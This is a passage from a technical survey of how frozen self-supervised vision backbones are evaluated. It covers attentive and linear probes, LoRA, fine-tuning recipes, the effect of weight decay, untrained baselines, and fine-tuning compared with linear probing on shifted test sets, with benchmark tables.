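| Efficient probe | 32 queries, value projection | 1.38 million |
| AIM, CAPI | query, key and value projections | 1.95 million |
| CAE | as AIM, plus query and output projections | about 3.1 million |
| V-JEPA | as CAE, plus a two-layer MLP | about 7.8 million |

The probes are named after the models they were first used with. AIM learns by predicting image patches in sequence, and V-JEPA by predicting features of hidden regions in video. CAE is a masked image model from *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), an early paper on attentive probing. The paper found that the attentive probe scored barely higher than the linear one for MoCo v3 (77.0% against 76.2%) and DINO (77.8% against 77.3%) but much higher for masked models, a pattern that later studies confirmed.

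CAPI needs an attentive probe more than the others do because it never forms a vector for the whole image. In *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict which of 16,384 learned clusters each hidden patch belongs to. Their probe has 2d² + (3 + c)d parameters for features of length d and c classes, about 3.1 million for CAPI's ViT-L. For each backbone they trained 30 probes, covering ten learning rates and three weight decay strengths, and chose one using a held-out tenth of the training images.

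Pretrained on ImageNet-1K, CAPI scored 82.9%, against 80.9% for iBOT and 79.4% for MAE, all with a ViT-L. Its lead over MAE was larger on SUN397, a scene dataset (70.9% against 61.8%), and largest on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions (43.7% against 19.3%). With more varied pretraining images it reached 83.8% on ImageNet, while the much larger DINOv2 ViT-g reached 87.4%. The paper's abstract says the 83.8% came from "simple linear probes", although the probe includes a trained attention layer. Comparing that score with other models' linear scores would overrate CAPI.

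The attentive probe doesn't rescue every masked model. In the same comparison a BEiT ViT-L scored only 40.8%, although a BEiT ViT-L had reached 85.2% after fine-tuning in the comparison with MAE. (The two had different pretraining data.)

### ImageNet results across kinds of pretraining

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* trained linear probes and efficient probes with 32 queries on the same frozen backbones for 90 epochs. The fine-tuned scores come from the original papers. Among the backbones, SigLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, like CLIP. AIMv2 learned to predict image patches and text in sequence, and DiT is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures.

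| Backbone | Linear | Attentive | Gain | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-S | 47.4 | 64.6 | 17.2 | 80.6 |
| MAE ViT-B | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 | 83.6 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.0 | 79.3 | 3.3 | 85.9 |
| SimMIM ViT-B | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 | 83.8 |
| BEiTv2 ViT-B | 79.0 | 81.7 | 2.7 | 85.0 |
| CAPI ViT-L | 81.5 | 83.6 | 2.1 | – |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 0.8 | 77.7 |
| DINO ViT-B | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 | 82.8 |
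| iBOT ViT-B | 78.7 | 79.2 | 0.5 | 84.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.4 | – |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 | – |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 | – |
| SigLIP ViT-L | 84.1 | 86.1 | 2.0 | – |
| AIMv2 ViT-L | 84.8 | 85.9 | 1.1 | – |
| DiT-XL | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 | – |

Attentive probing helps most for models whose objective acts on patches, and the gain shrinks as MAE models get larger. Models with a loss on the class token gain about half a point.

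A few rankings change under attentive probing. MAE's ViT-B trails BYOL by 6.6 points under the linear probe and leads it by 0.5 under the attentive one. The paper takes this as a challenge to the view that masked models are weaker, but BYOL is a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters here and MAE's ViT-B has 87 million, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two objectives. SigLIP and DINOv2 make a fairer comparison because both use a ViT-L. SigLIP is 1.1 points behind under the linear probe and 0.5 ahead under the attentive one, probably because its linear probe reads a plain average of the patches. CAPI also overtakes CLIP, by 0.2 points. CAPI's linear score is uncertain because it has no class token, so each study has to choose its own summary of the patches. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues got 76.2% with the average.

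Attentive probing leaves the five ViT-B models from the first section in the same order (BEiTv2, iBOT, DINO, MAE, SimMIM), so the rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy is still 0.6. But the gaps shrink a lot, with SimMIM's deficit to DINO falling from 25.8 points to 12.7 and MAE's from 9.6 to 2.2. Across the eight backbones in the table with a fine-tuned score, the correlation with fine-tuned accuracy is 0.52 for the linear probe and 0.76 for the attentive probe. This is some evidence that the attentive probe tracks fine-tuning better, but eight models of mixed size and architecture aren't enough to settle it.

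MAE also needs a long probe schedule. After 10 epochs its attentive probe scores 60.0%, well below its final 75.6%, while the other eleven models in that test are within 3% of their final accuracy. A study that trains its probes briefly will underrate MAE in particular.

On iNaturalist 2021, the reversals can be larger. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, MAE's ViT-B trails DINO's by 20 points under a linear probe (43.3% against 63.7%) but leads by 0.6 under an attentive probe (70.7% against 70.1%). With a ViT-L, MAE goes from 14.7 points behind iBOT to 2.0 ahead. Darcet and colleagues also compared MAE and iBOT ViT-Ls on iNaturalist 2021 with an attentive probe, but iBOT led by 1.2 points. The two studies report similar ImageNet scores for MAE (79.5% and 79.4%) but different iNaturalist scores (76.3% and 69.3%). They used different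 probes and training recipes, and a change of recipe can evidently reverse the order of models this close together.

### Comparison with low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small correction BA, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a rank-8 correction to a 768 × 768 matrix, A and B together have 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* tested more than 40 LoRA variants on MAE's ViT-B. The table gives the main ImageNet comparisons.

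| Method | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 769,000 | 67.7 |
| Efficient probe, D_o = 384 | 750,000 | 74.9 |
| Efficient probe, D_o = 768 | 1.38 million | 75.6 |
| Best LoRA, all blocks | 1.95 million | 76.7 |
| LoRA on value matrices, with efficient probe | 850,000 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 87 million | 83.6 |

LoRA applied to a single block is less accurate than the efficient probe at a similar number of parameters. LoRA applied to every block is slightly more accurate than the probe, and combining the two is more accurate still. This suggests that pooling the patches well and adjusting the features improve accuracy in partly separate ways.

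The best of these scores is still 6.6 points below full fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from the heavier augmentation and other settings in He and colleagues' recipe, so the table doesn't show how much of it requires changing all 87 million weights. The gap does suggest that MAE's fine-tuned score depends on more than good pooling.

### Whether the probe learns the task itself

An attentive probe is a small trainable network, so a good score could reflect what that network learned from the labels instead of what the backbone already provided. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) points out that any probe's score reflects both the representation and the observer fitted to it, and that an observer with enough capacity can memorise. The concern is greatest for probes like V-JEPA's, which amount to an extra transformer block. Partial fine-tuning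 also trains a block, but starts it from pretrained weights.

With 48 queries and D_o = 96, the efficient probe on MAE's ViT-B has 36,864 parameters in its queries, 73,728 in W_V and 97,000 in its classifier. The total, 207,592, is a little over a quarter of the linear probe's 769,000. The efficient probe still scores 70.3% against the linear probe's 67.7%, so extra parameters can't explain the gain. Larger probes also add little. On MAE's ViT-L, the efficient probe with 128 queries reaches 79.4%, slightly better than a SigLIP-style probe with over 11 million more parameters.

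However, parameter count doesn't fully measure what a probe can learn, because even a small non-linear head can do things that no linear head can, as in the four-point example. So the 70.3% result shows that a modest amount of selection uncovers information that a linear probe misses, but it doesn't show that the information was there in linear form.

Other results make it unlikely that most of the gain is task learning. A probe that relied on learning the task should do worst when labels are few. With 5% of the ImageNet labels, the efficient probe closes 74.8% of the gap between MAE's linear and fine-tuned scores, compared with 49.7% when it has all the labels, though this is partly because fine-tuning also suffers from the shortage. Darcet and colleagues also pooled CAPI's patches without using labels, by reusing an attention layer from the predictor that CAPI trains with the backbone during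 pretraining. A linear classifier on that layer's output reached 81.1% on ImageNet and 69.6% on iNaturalist 2021, compared with 77.1% and 49.1% for a plain average.

The most direct evidence comes from moving a trained probe to another dataset. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* trained the efficient probe on Stanford Cars, discarded the classifier and ran k-NN evaluation on the pooled features. On ImageNet, these features scored 51.7%, against 46.1% for MAE without the probe. Telling car models apart is of little use for most ImageNet classes, so the probe must have learned something general, perhaps to weight the main object over the background. LoRA trained on Stanford Cars scored 45.8% on ImageNet but 75.4% on Stanford Cars, against the probe's 70.0%, which fits the idea that LoRA specialises the features more.

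To check whether the queries locate the object, the study also replaced one query's weights with uniform ones and measured the drop in accuracy. The drop was larger for queries that had more of their weight inside the human-drawn box around the object.

Probes can still memorise the training set when it is small, and how much they can memorise depends on their design as well as their size. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested many probes on CUB, which has about 6,000 training images. Probes that read MAE's patches in a fixed order, with a separate coefficient for each position, fitted the training labels closely but scored only 7 to 11% on the test images. A linear classifier on the class token scored 28.9%, and the largest attention-based probe scored 70.1%.

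Their results also show that an attentive probe can underrate a model. On CUB, a linear classifier on DINOv2's class token scored 89.5%, while the best probe that read only patch tokens scored 87.3% with about 3 million parameters. DINOv2 trains its class token directly, so a probe that leaves it out has to rebuild a summary the backbone already contains.

Training the same probe on shuffled labels is one way to separate the probe's contribution from the backbone's. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, trains probes of increasing width on true and shuffled labels. If widening the probe improves its performance much more on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, the representation holds information that a wider probe can extract. The same control would work for attentive probes on images.

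Researchers more often use one probe for every backbone. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) does this with a probe of 15.9 million parameters, about 5% of the encoder's size, and argues that unequal probe capacity therefore can't explain the models' ranking. That is true, but the same probe may still suit one backbone better than another. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026), a probe of 4.3 million parameters raised V-JEPA's correlation score from 0.37 to 0.44 but lowered the scores of two other models. The researchers had chosen the probe's settings from 36 candidates based on how well they worked on V-JEPA.

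### Why full fine-tuning has become rare

Eight of the 19 backbones in the efficient-probing study have a fine-tuned ImageNet score. All eight were pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone, so the study has no fine-tuned score for any backbone pretrained on a larger dataset. The paper explains the missing scores by describing fine-tuning as compute-intensive and unsustainable at scale.

Fine-tuning DINOv3's largest model, which has seven billion parameters, takes 112 gigabytes of memory before the network processes any images, because a standard optimiser stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages at four bytes each. A frozen copy at half precision needs 14 gigabytes. Fine-tuning also requires sending gradients back through the whole network for every image in every epoch, and repeating this for each learning rate and weight decay that researchers try. With a frozen backbone, they can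 compute the features once and train many heads on them.

Attentive probing gives up part of this saving. Storing one class token per ImageNet training image takes about 2 gigabytes for a ViT-B at half precision, but storing all 196 patch tokens takes about 385 gigabytes. *The TIME Machine* (2026) reports that unpooled video features would have needed terabytes of storage, so its attentive probes used only 5% of the training data, about 48 clips per class. The efficient-probing study instead ran the backbone on every image in every epoch, which takes more computation than reading stored features but much less than fine-tuning. Despite these demands, attentive probing has become common, and *OneVision-Encoder* (2026), which uses it to evaluate its video model, calls the protocol widely adopted.

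There is also a practical reason to evaluate frozen models. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues note that most users can't fine-tune because they lack the data, processors or expertise. For them, a frozen score measures the model as they will use it.

The missing fine-tuning scores matter to anyone who can fine-tune. The ViT-L versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 score 87.1% and 87.0% under the attentive probe, and the comparison doesn't show which would be the better starting point. Anyone choosing a model to fine-tune from frozen scores alone would have misjudged SimMIM, which is last of the five ViT-B models under both probes but not after fine-tuning.

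Frozen-feature evaluation and full fine-tuning still rank models differently in recent work. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, the paper's ViT-L beats data2vec 2.0's by 4.7 points of mean IoU on ADE20K segmentation with a light decoder on frozen features, but data2vec 2.0 does better after full fine-tuning on the same dataset.

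## Sensitivity of both scores to the training recipe

Many of the scores compared so far come from recipes that developers tuned for their own model. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by scoring the same published checkpoints under one another's recipes. MoCo v3's ViT-S reaches 73.2% on ImageNet with its own linear probing recipe and 47.8% with DINO's.

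### Linear probes under borrowed recipes

Lee and colleagues tested six self-supervised models and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. All are ViT-S except MAE, for which they used a ViT-B because there was no published ViT-S checkpoint. Among the self-supervised models, MSN matches the features of a partly masked view to those of an unmasked one, and Mugs learns to tell single images apart, as well as small groups of similar images and larger groups.

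The three recipes differ in many ways. The DINO recipe uses a learning rate of 0.001 and, for a ViT-S, trains the classifier on the class tokens of the last four blocks. The MoCo v3 recipe uses a learning rate of 3 and features from one block. The MAE recipe also uses features from one block but applies batch normalisation (BN) before the classifier. The last two columns of the table show the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes with BN added. All figures are ImageNet accuracy.

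| Model | k-NN | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO + BN | MoCo v3 + BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Mugs | 75.4 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| iBOT | 74.9 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| MSN | 74.8 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| DINO | 74.4 | 76.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
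| MAE (ViT-B) | 27.3 | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

MAE's score ranges from 32.3% to 67.3% across the three original recipes, while the supervised model's score varies by about half a point. The recipe also changes the ranking. DINO scores 29 points above MoCo v3 under DINO's recipe but 2.7 points below it under MoCo v3's.

### Feature scale and batch normalisation

A linear classifier computes scores Wz + b from the features z. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

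$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, g\, z^\top$$

where g is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose a second backbone gives the same features multiplied by a constant c, so that z = cu. The scores are then Vu + b with V = cW, and multiplying the update by c gives

$$V \leftarrow V - \eta\, c^2\, g\, u^\top$$

Making features ten times larger acts like making the learning rate a hundred times larger. A learning rate that suits one backbone can be far too high or too low for another, even when their features contain the same information.

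A single constant can't explain the whole table. Lee and colleagues found that the features of MoCo v3 and MAE are more widely spread than those of the other models, so by this rule they should suit a low learning rate, yet these two models fail at DINO's low rate. Differences in scale between features of the same backbone probably matter too. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, the classifier learns from the first 10,000 times faster. A rate low enough to keep training stable on the first feature barely trains the weight on the second, even if the second is the one that separates the classes.

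Batch normalisation deals with both problems by giving every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the batch. At test time it uses running averages of the batch statistics. Lee and colleagues switched off the layer's optional trainable scale and shift, so it added no parameters. The probe is still linear, as the first section showed.

When all three recipes include normalisation, each model's scores differ by 0.1 to 1.6 points between recipes, and every recipe gives the same ranking of the seven models as k-NN evaluation. Under MoCo v3's original recipe, the rank correlation with k-NN was 0.61.

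How well linear probing agrees with k-NN probably depends on which models are compared. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* reports k-NN and linear accuracy for seven ViT-L models, averaging the patch tokens and applying batch normalisation before the linear probe. The rank correlation is again only 0.61. I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden image regions, has the third-best k-NN accuracy (60.2%) but the worst linear accuracy (68.4%). So normalisation makes a linear probe much less sensitive to its recipe, but it doesn't make linear probing and k-NN measure the same thing. A later section covers the tests of normalisation by Marks and colleagues across 26 models.

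### Fine-tuning under borrowed recipes

Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with end-to-end fine-tuning on four datasets, leaving out MAE. DINO's recipe trains for 1,000 epochs on the smaller datasets at a learning rate of 0.000005. MoCo v3's recipe trains for 100 epochs at a rate 60 times higher. Both distort the training images heavily. A third recipe, "Short", trains for 50 epochs at a fairly high rate with almost no regularisation, because strong regularisation can raise scores regardless of feature quality. The table shows accuracy on Stanford Cars.

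| Model | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | Short recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.8 | 88.5 | 80.3 |
| Mugs | 91.1 | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| iBOT | 92.4 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| MSN | 92.7 | 80.2 | 8.0 |
| DINO | 92.2 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 49.3 | 89.4 | 41.5 |

The accuracy of DINO's ViT-S falls from 92.2% to 11.0% when the recipe changes, while the supervised model stays between 80% and 89%. MoCo v3 shows the opposite pattern to DINO. The MoCo v3 column is a slightly imperfect comparison, because the MoCo v3 paper gives no recipe for Stanford Cars and Lee and colleagues used its recipe for a flower dataset instead.

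The supervised model's score varies least across recipes, but four of the five self-supervised models beat it under DINO's recipe. A researcher who can search over recipes would prefer DINO, and one limited to a single short run would prefer the supervised model or Mugs. MAE's normalised probe suits every model for linear evaluation, but no fine-tuning recipe does. A fair fine-tuning comparison therefore needs a separate recipe search for each checkpoint, like the one Li and colleagues ran for their ViT-B detectors.

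### Weight decay during pretraining

Mugs was nearly as steady as the supervised model. To find out why, Lee and colleagues removed parts of Mugs' objective, which made little difference except when only the small-group task remained. They then pretrained DINO with Mugs' settings, which made DINO steady too. By changing those settings one or a few at a time, they found that weight decay was responsible.

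Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which discourages large weights. DINO, iBOT and MSN raise it from 0.04 to 0.4 during pretraining, while Mugs raises it only to 0.2. When Lee and colleagues gave DINO the milder schedule and changed nothing else, its accuracy on Stanford Cars under MoCo v3's recipe rose from 24.0% to 87.2%, while its linear accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.1% to 73.7%.

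The test was repeated with five methods, each pretrained for 100 epochs at several strengths of decay. The results below are for iBOT and show linear accuracy on ImageNet and fine-tuned accuracy on Stanford Cars.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Linear probing | Fine-tuned, DINO recipe | Fine-tuned, MoCo v3 recipe | Fine-tuned, Short recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 rising to 0.4 | 74.3 | 92.0 | 55.7 | 21.8 |
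| 0.04 rising to 0.2 | 74.8 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 71.4 |
| 0.04 throughout | 74.2 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| None | 70.9 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 73.6 |

The first and third rows have almost the same linear accuracy, but their scores under the Short recipe differ by 59 points. A developer who chose the weight decay by linear probing would not notice this difference. SimSiam's second recipe, which raised detection scores without raising linear accuracy, also changed the weight decay, along with the learning rate.

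Lee and colleagues mostly measure how well a backbone tolerates different fine-tuning recipes, though they say that weight decay governs "transferability". Under the slow recipe, which gave most models their best scores, the strongest decay scored highest, 4.2 points above a constant decay of 0.04. The developers of DINO and iBOT therefore had a good reason to choose it.

It is less clear why weight decay has this effect. Lee and colleagues observed that models pretrained with the milder schedule had flatter loss surfaces early in fine-tuning than those with the strongest decay, and that fine-tuning changed their early and middle layers less. These are correlations, measured on Stanford Cars for DINO and Mugs only. A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that scale is again the cause. The optimisers in all three recipes move each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning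 rate, so the same step changes a backbone with small weights proportionally more. Strong decay would then act like a higher learning rate in fine-tuning. This would explain why strongly decayed models fail under the faster recipes and why the models with little or no decay learned slowly under DINO's recipe.

### Which features the probe reads

Normalisation doesn't determine which features the probe should use. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* reports that switching between the class token and the patch average reverses a ranking of ViT-S models by ImageNet accuracy. The ranking includes the paper's own model, Bootleg, which predicts features from several depths of a teacher network.

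| Model | Linear, patch average | Linear, class token | k-NN, patch average | k-NN, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootleg | 69.8 | 70.4 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| iBOT | 68.8 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 75.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 66.0 | 73.1 | 51.2 | 69.3 |
| DINO | 62.4 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 74.6 |

Bootleg ranks first with the patch average and last with the class token under either protocol. DINO's k-NN accuracy differs by 31 points between the two, which is more than most differences between methods. The paper's main results use the better of the two linear scores for each model, which is reasonable because DINO applies its loss to the class token, while some models, such as I-JEPA, have no class token. Attentive probing avoids having to choose between the class token and the patch average by learning how to combine the tokens.

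Probes also differ in how many layers they use. De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, follow DINO's convention of concatenating the class tokens of the last four blocks for a ViT-S, and the last class token with the patch average for a ViT-B. The classifier's input has 1,536 dimensions in both cases, which keeps the head the same size, but a comparison between the two backbones mixes the effect of a larger network with the effect of a different input.

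The best layer to probe may not be near the end. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model trained by contrasting images with their captions has its strongest features for tasks such as captioning and localisation in the middle of the network. A probe on the final output would have underrated this model. Its detection version, PEspatial, nearly matched the frozen DINOv3 detector on COCO.

Other studies disagree about how general this is. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work found gains from intermediate layers in models that predict patches in sequence but none in DINOv2. The study ran nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 models and 18 datasets, averaging the patch tokens each time and probing eight locations inside the block at every layer. The best location beat the final output by up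 to 10 points. It was the activation inside the block's MLP in 65% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset, and the block's normal output in only 6%.

Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by test accuracy, which makes it an optimistic benchmark. They therefore also tested a fixed choice, the MLP activation in the last block. It beat the usual output in 64% of pairs and recovered 42% of the possible gain on average. For the ViT-L models, the average gain was 2.3 points for a supervised ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3. Part of the gain may come from using a larger probe, since the activation usually has several times as many dimensions as the block's output. The baseline also ignores the class token, which is often the better input for DINOv2.

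Even moving the probe from the final output to the last activation can reorder models. On iWildCam (wildlife-camera photographs), a probe on the final output ranks AIMv2 first with 71.6%, then DINOv2 with 70.1% and DINOv3 with 67.1%. A probe on the last activation ranks DINOv3 first with 72.9%, then DINOv2 with 72.2% and AIMv2 with 71.3%. Probing at the best location helps more on datasets where the usual probe does badly (rank correlation 0.87), so the final layer is a safer choice for photos of pets and flowers than for sketches or microscope images.

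### The size of the search

A researcher can also deal with feature scale by trying many settings and keeping the best, which takes little compute when the backbone is frozen. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* trains 25 heads for each type of probe, covering five learning rates and five weight decay values. De Plaen and colleagues instead standardise the features with statistics computed over ImageNet, so that they can use one learning rate for every model.

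The search over probe heads can determine which of two models scores higher, especially when it also varies the probe's input. With the 25-head search on the last layer, MAE's ViT-L beats data2vec 2.0's by 75.5% to 72.7%. In the same paper, data2vec 2.0 wins by 77.9% to 76.9% under I-JEPA's protocol, whose 24 heads include some that read the last four layers together. The protocols also differ in training length and optimiser, so the extra layers may not explain the whole change. Larger searches also tend to favour the models that are hardest to probe, because unusual settings can improve their scores the most.

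The 25-head search chooses its settings on the same validation images used for the reported score. With 50,000 images, this probably inflates the score by no more than a few tenths of a point. The inflation would be larger on small datasets. For a benchmark with 1,000 training images per task, the paper chose among 121 settings using 200 images held out from training.

Once the probe is well tuned, variation in pretraining can matter more. When the paper pretrained I-JEPA's ViT-S with three random seeds, linear accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 for MAE. The paper's reproduction of I-JEPA's ViT-L scored 69.7% under I-JEPA's own protocol, while the original paper reported 77.5%. The protocol did not cause this gap, since it reproduced the published score of an official I-JEPA checkpoint to within 0.2 points.

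### The untrained-network baseline

A linear probe can score well even on an untrained network. To measure this effect, researchers freeze a randomly initialized network with the same architecture as the pretrained one and train the same probe on it. The difference between the two networks' probe scores estimates what pretraining added. Fine-tuning has a similar baseline, training from random weights, but in that case the whole network learns from the labels.

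Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why linear probes can work on random features. Each unit of an untrained network computes an arbitrary function of the image. Many smooth targets, such as an object's position, can be written as a weighted average over infinitely many such functions. A linear probe on d random units can approximate that average, and in their analysis the expected squared error is at most a constant divided by d. A wide enough random network therefore allows a good linear readout of any such target.

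The experiments testing this used realistic widths and images whose contents were known exactly. SVG-World consists of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and the probe predicts their positions. 3D Shapes and dSprites show simple objects, MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm, and CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the targets that the probe predicts. The last column gives the score of a linear probe on the raw pixels of a 32 by 32 copy of each image.

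| Dataset | Backbone | Pretrained | Untrained | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| SVG-World | ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| dSprites | DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.39 | 0.07 | – |

DINOv3 reaches an R² of 0.96 for the size and colour of objects on 3D Shapes, but this is not strong evidence of learning, because the untrained network scores the same and the pixels score higher. The lower score of 0.39 on CelebA is better evidence, because the untrained network reaches only 0.07. The ResNet-50 result needs some caution, because the untrained network's normalisation layers had no useful statistics, and Kutluozen and colleagues left it out of their overall counts.

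The untrained baseline's score also depends on the recipe. The probe adds a penalty α‖W‖² to the squared error, which discourages large weights. With a fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3 scored only 0.33 on SVG-World, and a penalty chosen by cross-validation raised this to 0.66. The pretrained score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The untrained features have 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones, so the classifier needs larger weights to use them and incurs a larger penalty. With the fixed penalty, the apparent benefit of pretraining would have been 0.55 instead of 0.25.

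Testing the probe on images unlike those it trained on can reveal more than comparison with an untrained network alone. SVG-World has the same layouts in two drawing styles, and Kutluozen and colleagues trained the probe on one style and tested it on the other. Predictions from the pretrained DINOv3 had an average correlation of 0.46 with the true positions, against 0.10 for the untrained network. CLIP scored 0.34, against 0.31 for its untrained version, although it had been far ahead when the probe was trained and tested on the same style.

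## Frozen and fine-tuned models on shifted test sets

Kutluozen and colleagues' test across drawing styles is a small example of a shifted test set. Fine-tuning is usually more accurate than linear probing on images like those in the training set, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that it is often less accurate on shifted ones. Over ten shifted test sets, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%. On new images of the same kind as the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%.

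### The ten test sets

Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and paired each with one or more shifted test sets. Living-17 has 17 animal classes. For the bear class, the training images show black bears and sloth bears, and the shifted test images show brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 is built the same way from 30 broader categories, such as fruit and insects. FMoW contains satellite images of places such as hospitals. The backbones were CLIP, MoCo v2 (MoCo with the two improvements from SimCLR) and a MoCo variant pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. The table shows accuracy on the shifted images.

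| Training images | Shifted test images | Backbone | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photo collection | MoCo v2 ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a near replica | MoCo v2 ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Living-17 | other species | MoCo v2 ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| Entity-30 | other subtypes | MoCo v2 ResNet-50 | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | satellite MoCo ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 32.0 |
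| DomainNet sketches | photos, clip art, paintings | CLIP ResNet-50 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a near replica | CLIP ViT-B | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet | renditions | CLIP ViT-B | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | sketches | CLIP ViT-B | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Adversarial | CLIP ViT-B | 45.7 | 27.8 |

On most datasets they fine-tuned with six learning rates, ran each three times, and chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution. They chose the strength of the linear probe's weight penalty the same way. ImageNet takes far more compute, so there they tried three learning rates per method and ran each once. They used the shifted images only for the final scores.

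Fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators closely followed the original collection procedure. The size of linear probing's lead depends heavily on the backbone. It averages 12.9 points on the five test sets with a CLIP backbone and 0.9 on the other five, or about 3.6 without CIFAR-10.1. The evidence for linear probing's advantage is therefore much weaker for purely self-supervised vision models than the overall average suggests.

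Ordinary overfitting, which would hurt accuracy with or without a shift, may explain some of the largest gap, 24 points on DomainNet. Fine-tuning scored lower than linear probing there even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), and DomainNet was the only one of the six training sets where this happened. Kumar and colleagues suggested that the roughly 20,000 training images were too few.

Living-17 shows more clearly how the backbone matters, because Kumar and colleagues tested four backbones on it. The MoCo v1 checkpoint is about 10 points worse on ImageNet than MoCo v2.

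| Backbone | Same kind: linear | Same kind: fine-tuned | Shifted: linear | Shifted: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 ResNet-50 | 92 | 96 | 66 | 71 |
| MoCo v2 ResNet-50 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 97.5 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 81.5 |

The result does not hold with the weaker MoCo v1 features, where fine-tuning beats linear probing under shift by 5 points. Feature quality is the likely reason, since MoCo v1 and v2 share an architecture and a dataset, and linear probing cannot improve poor features.

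### Why features change unevenly

To explain the loss, Kumar and colleagues analysed a model with two linear layers. An image is a vector x of d numbers, the backbone is a matrix B that turns it into k features Bx, and the head is a vector v, so the model predicts vᵀBx. For one training image with label y and squared error L, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, B x$$

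Every update to B is a multiple of vxᵀ. If a direction u is orthogonal to all the training images, then xᵀu = 0 and no update changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training images span. The head adapts to these changed features, but the model also applies it to images whose features have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

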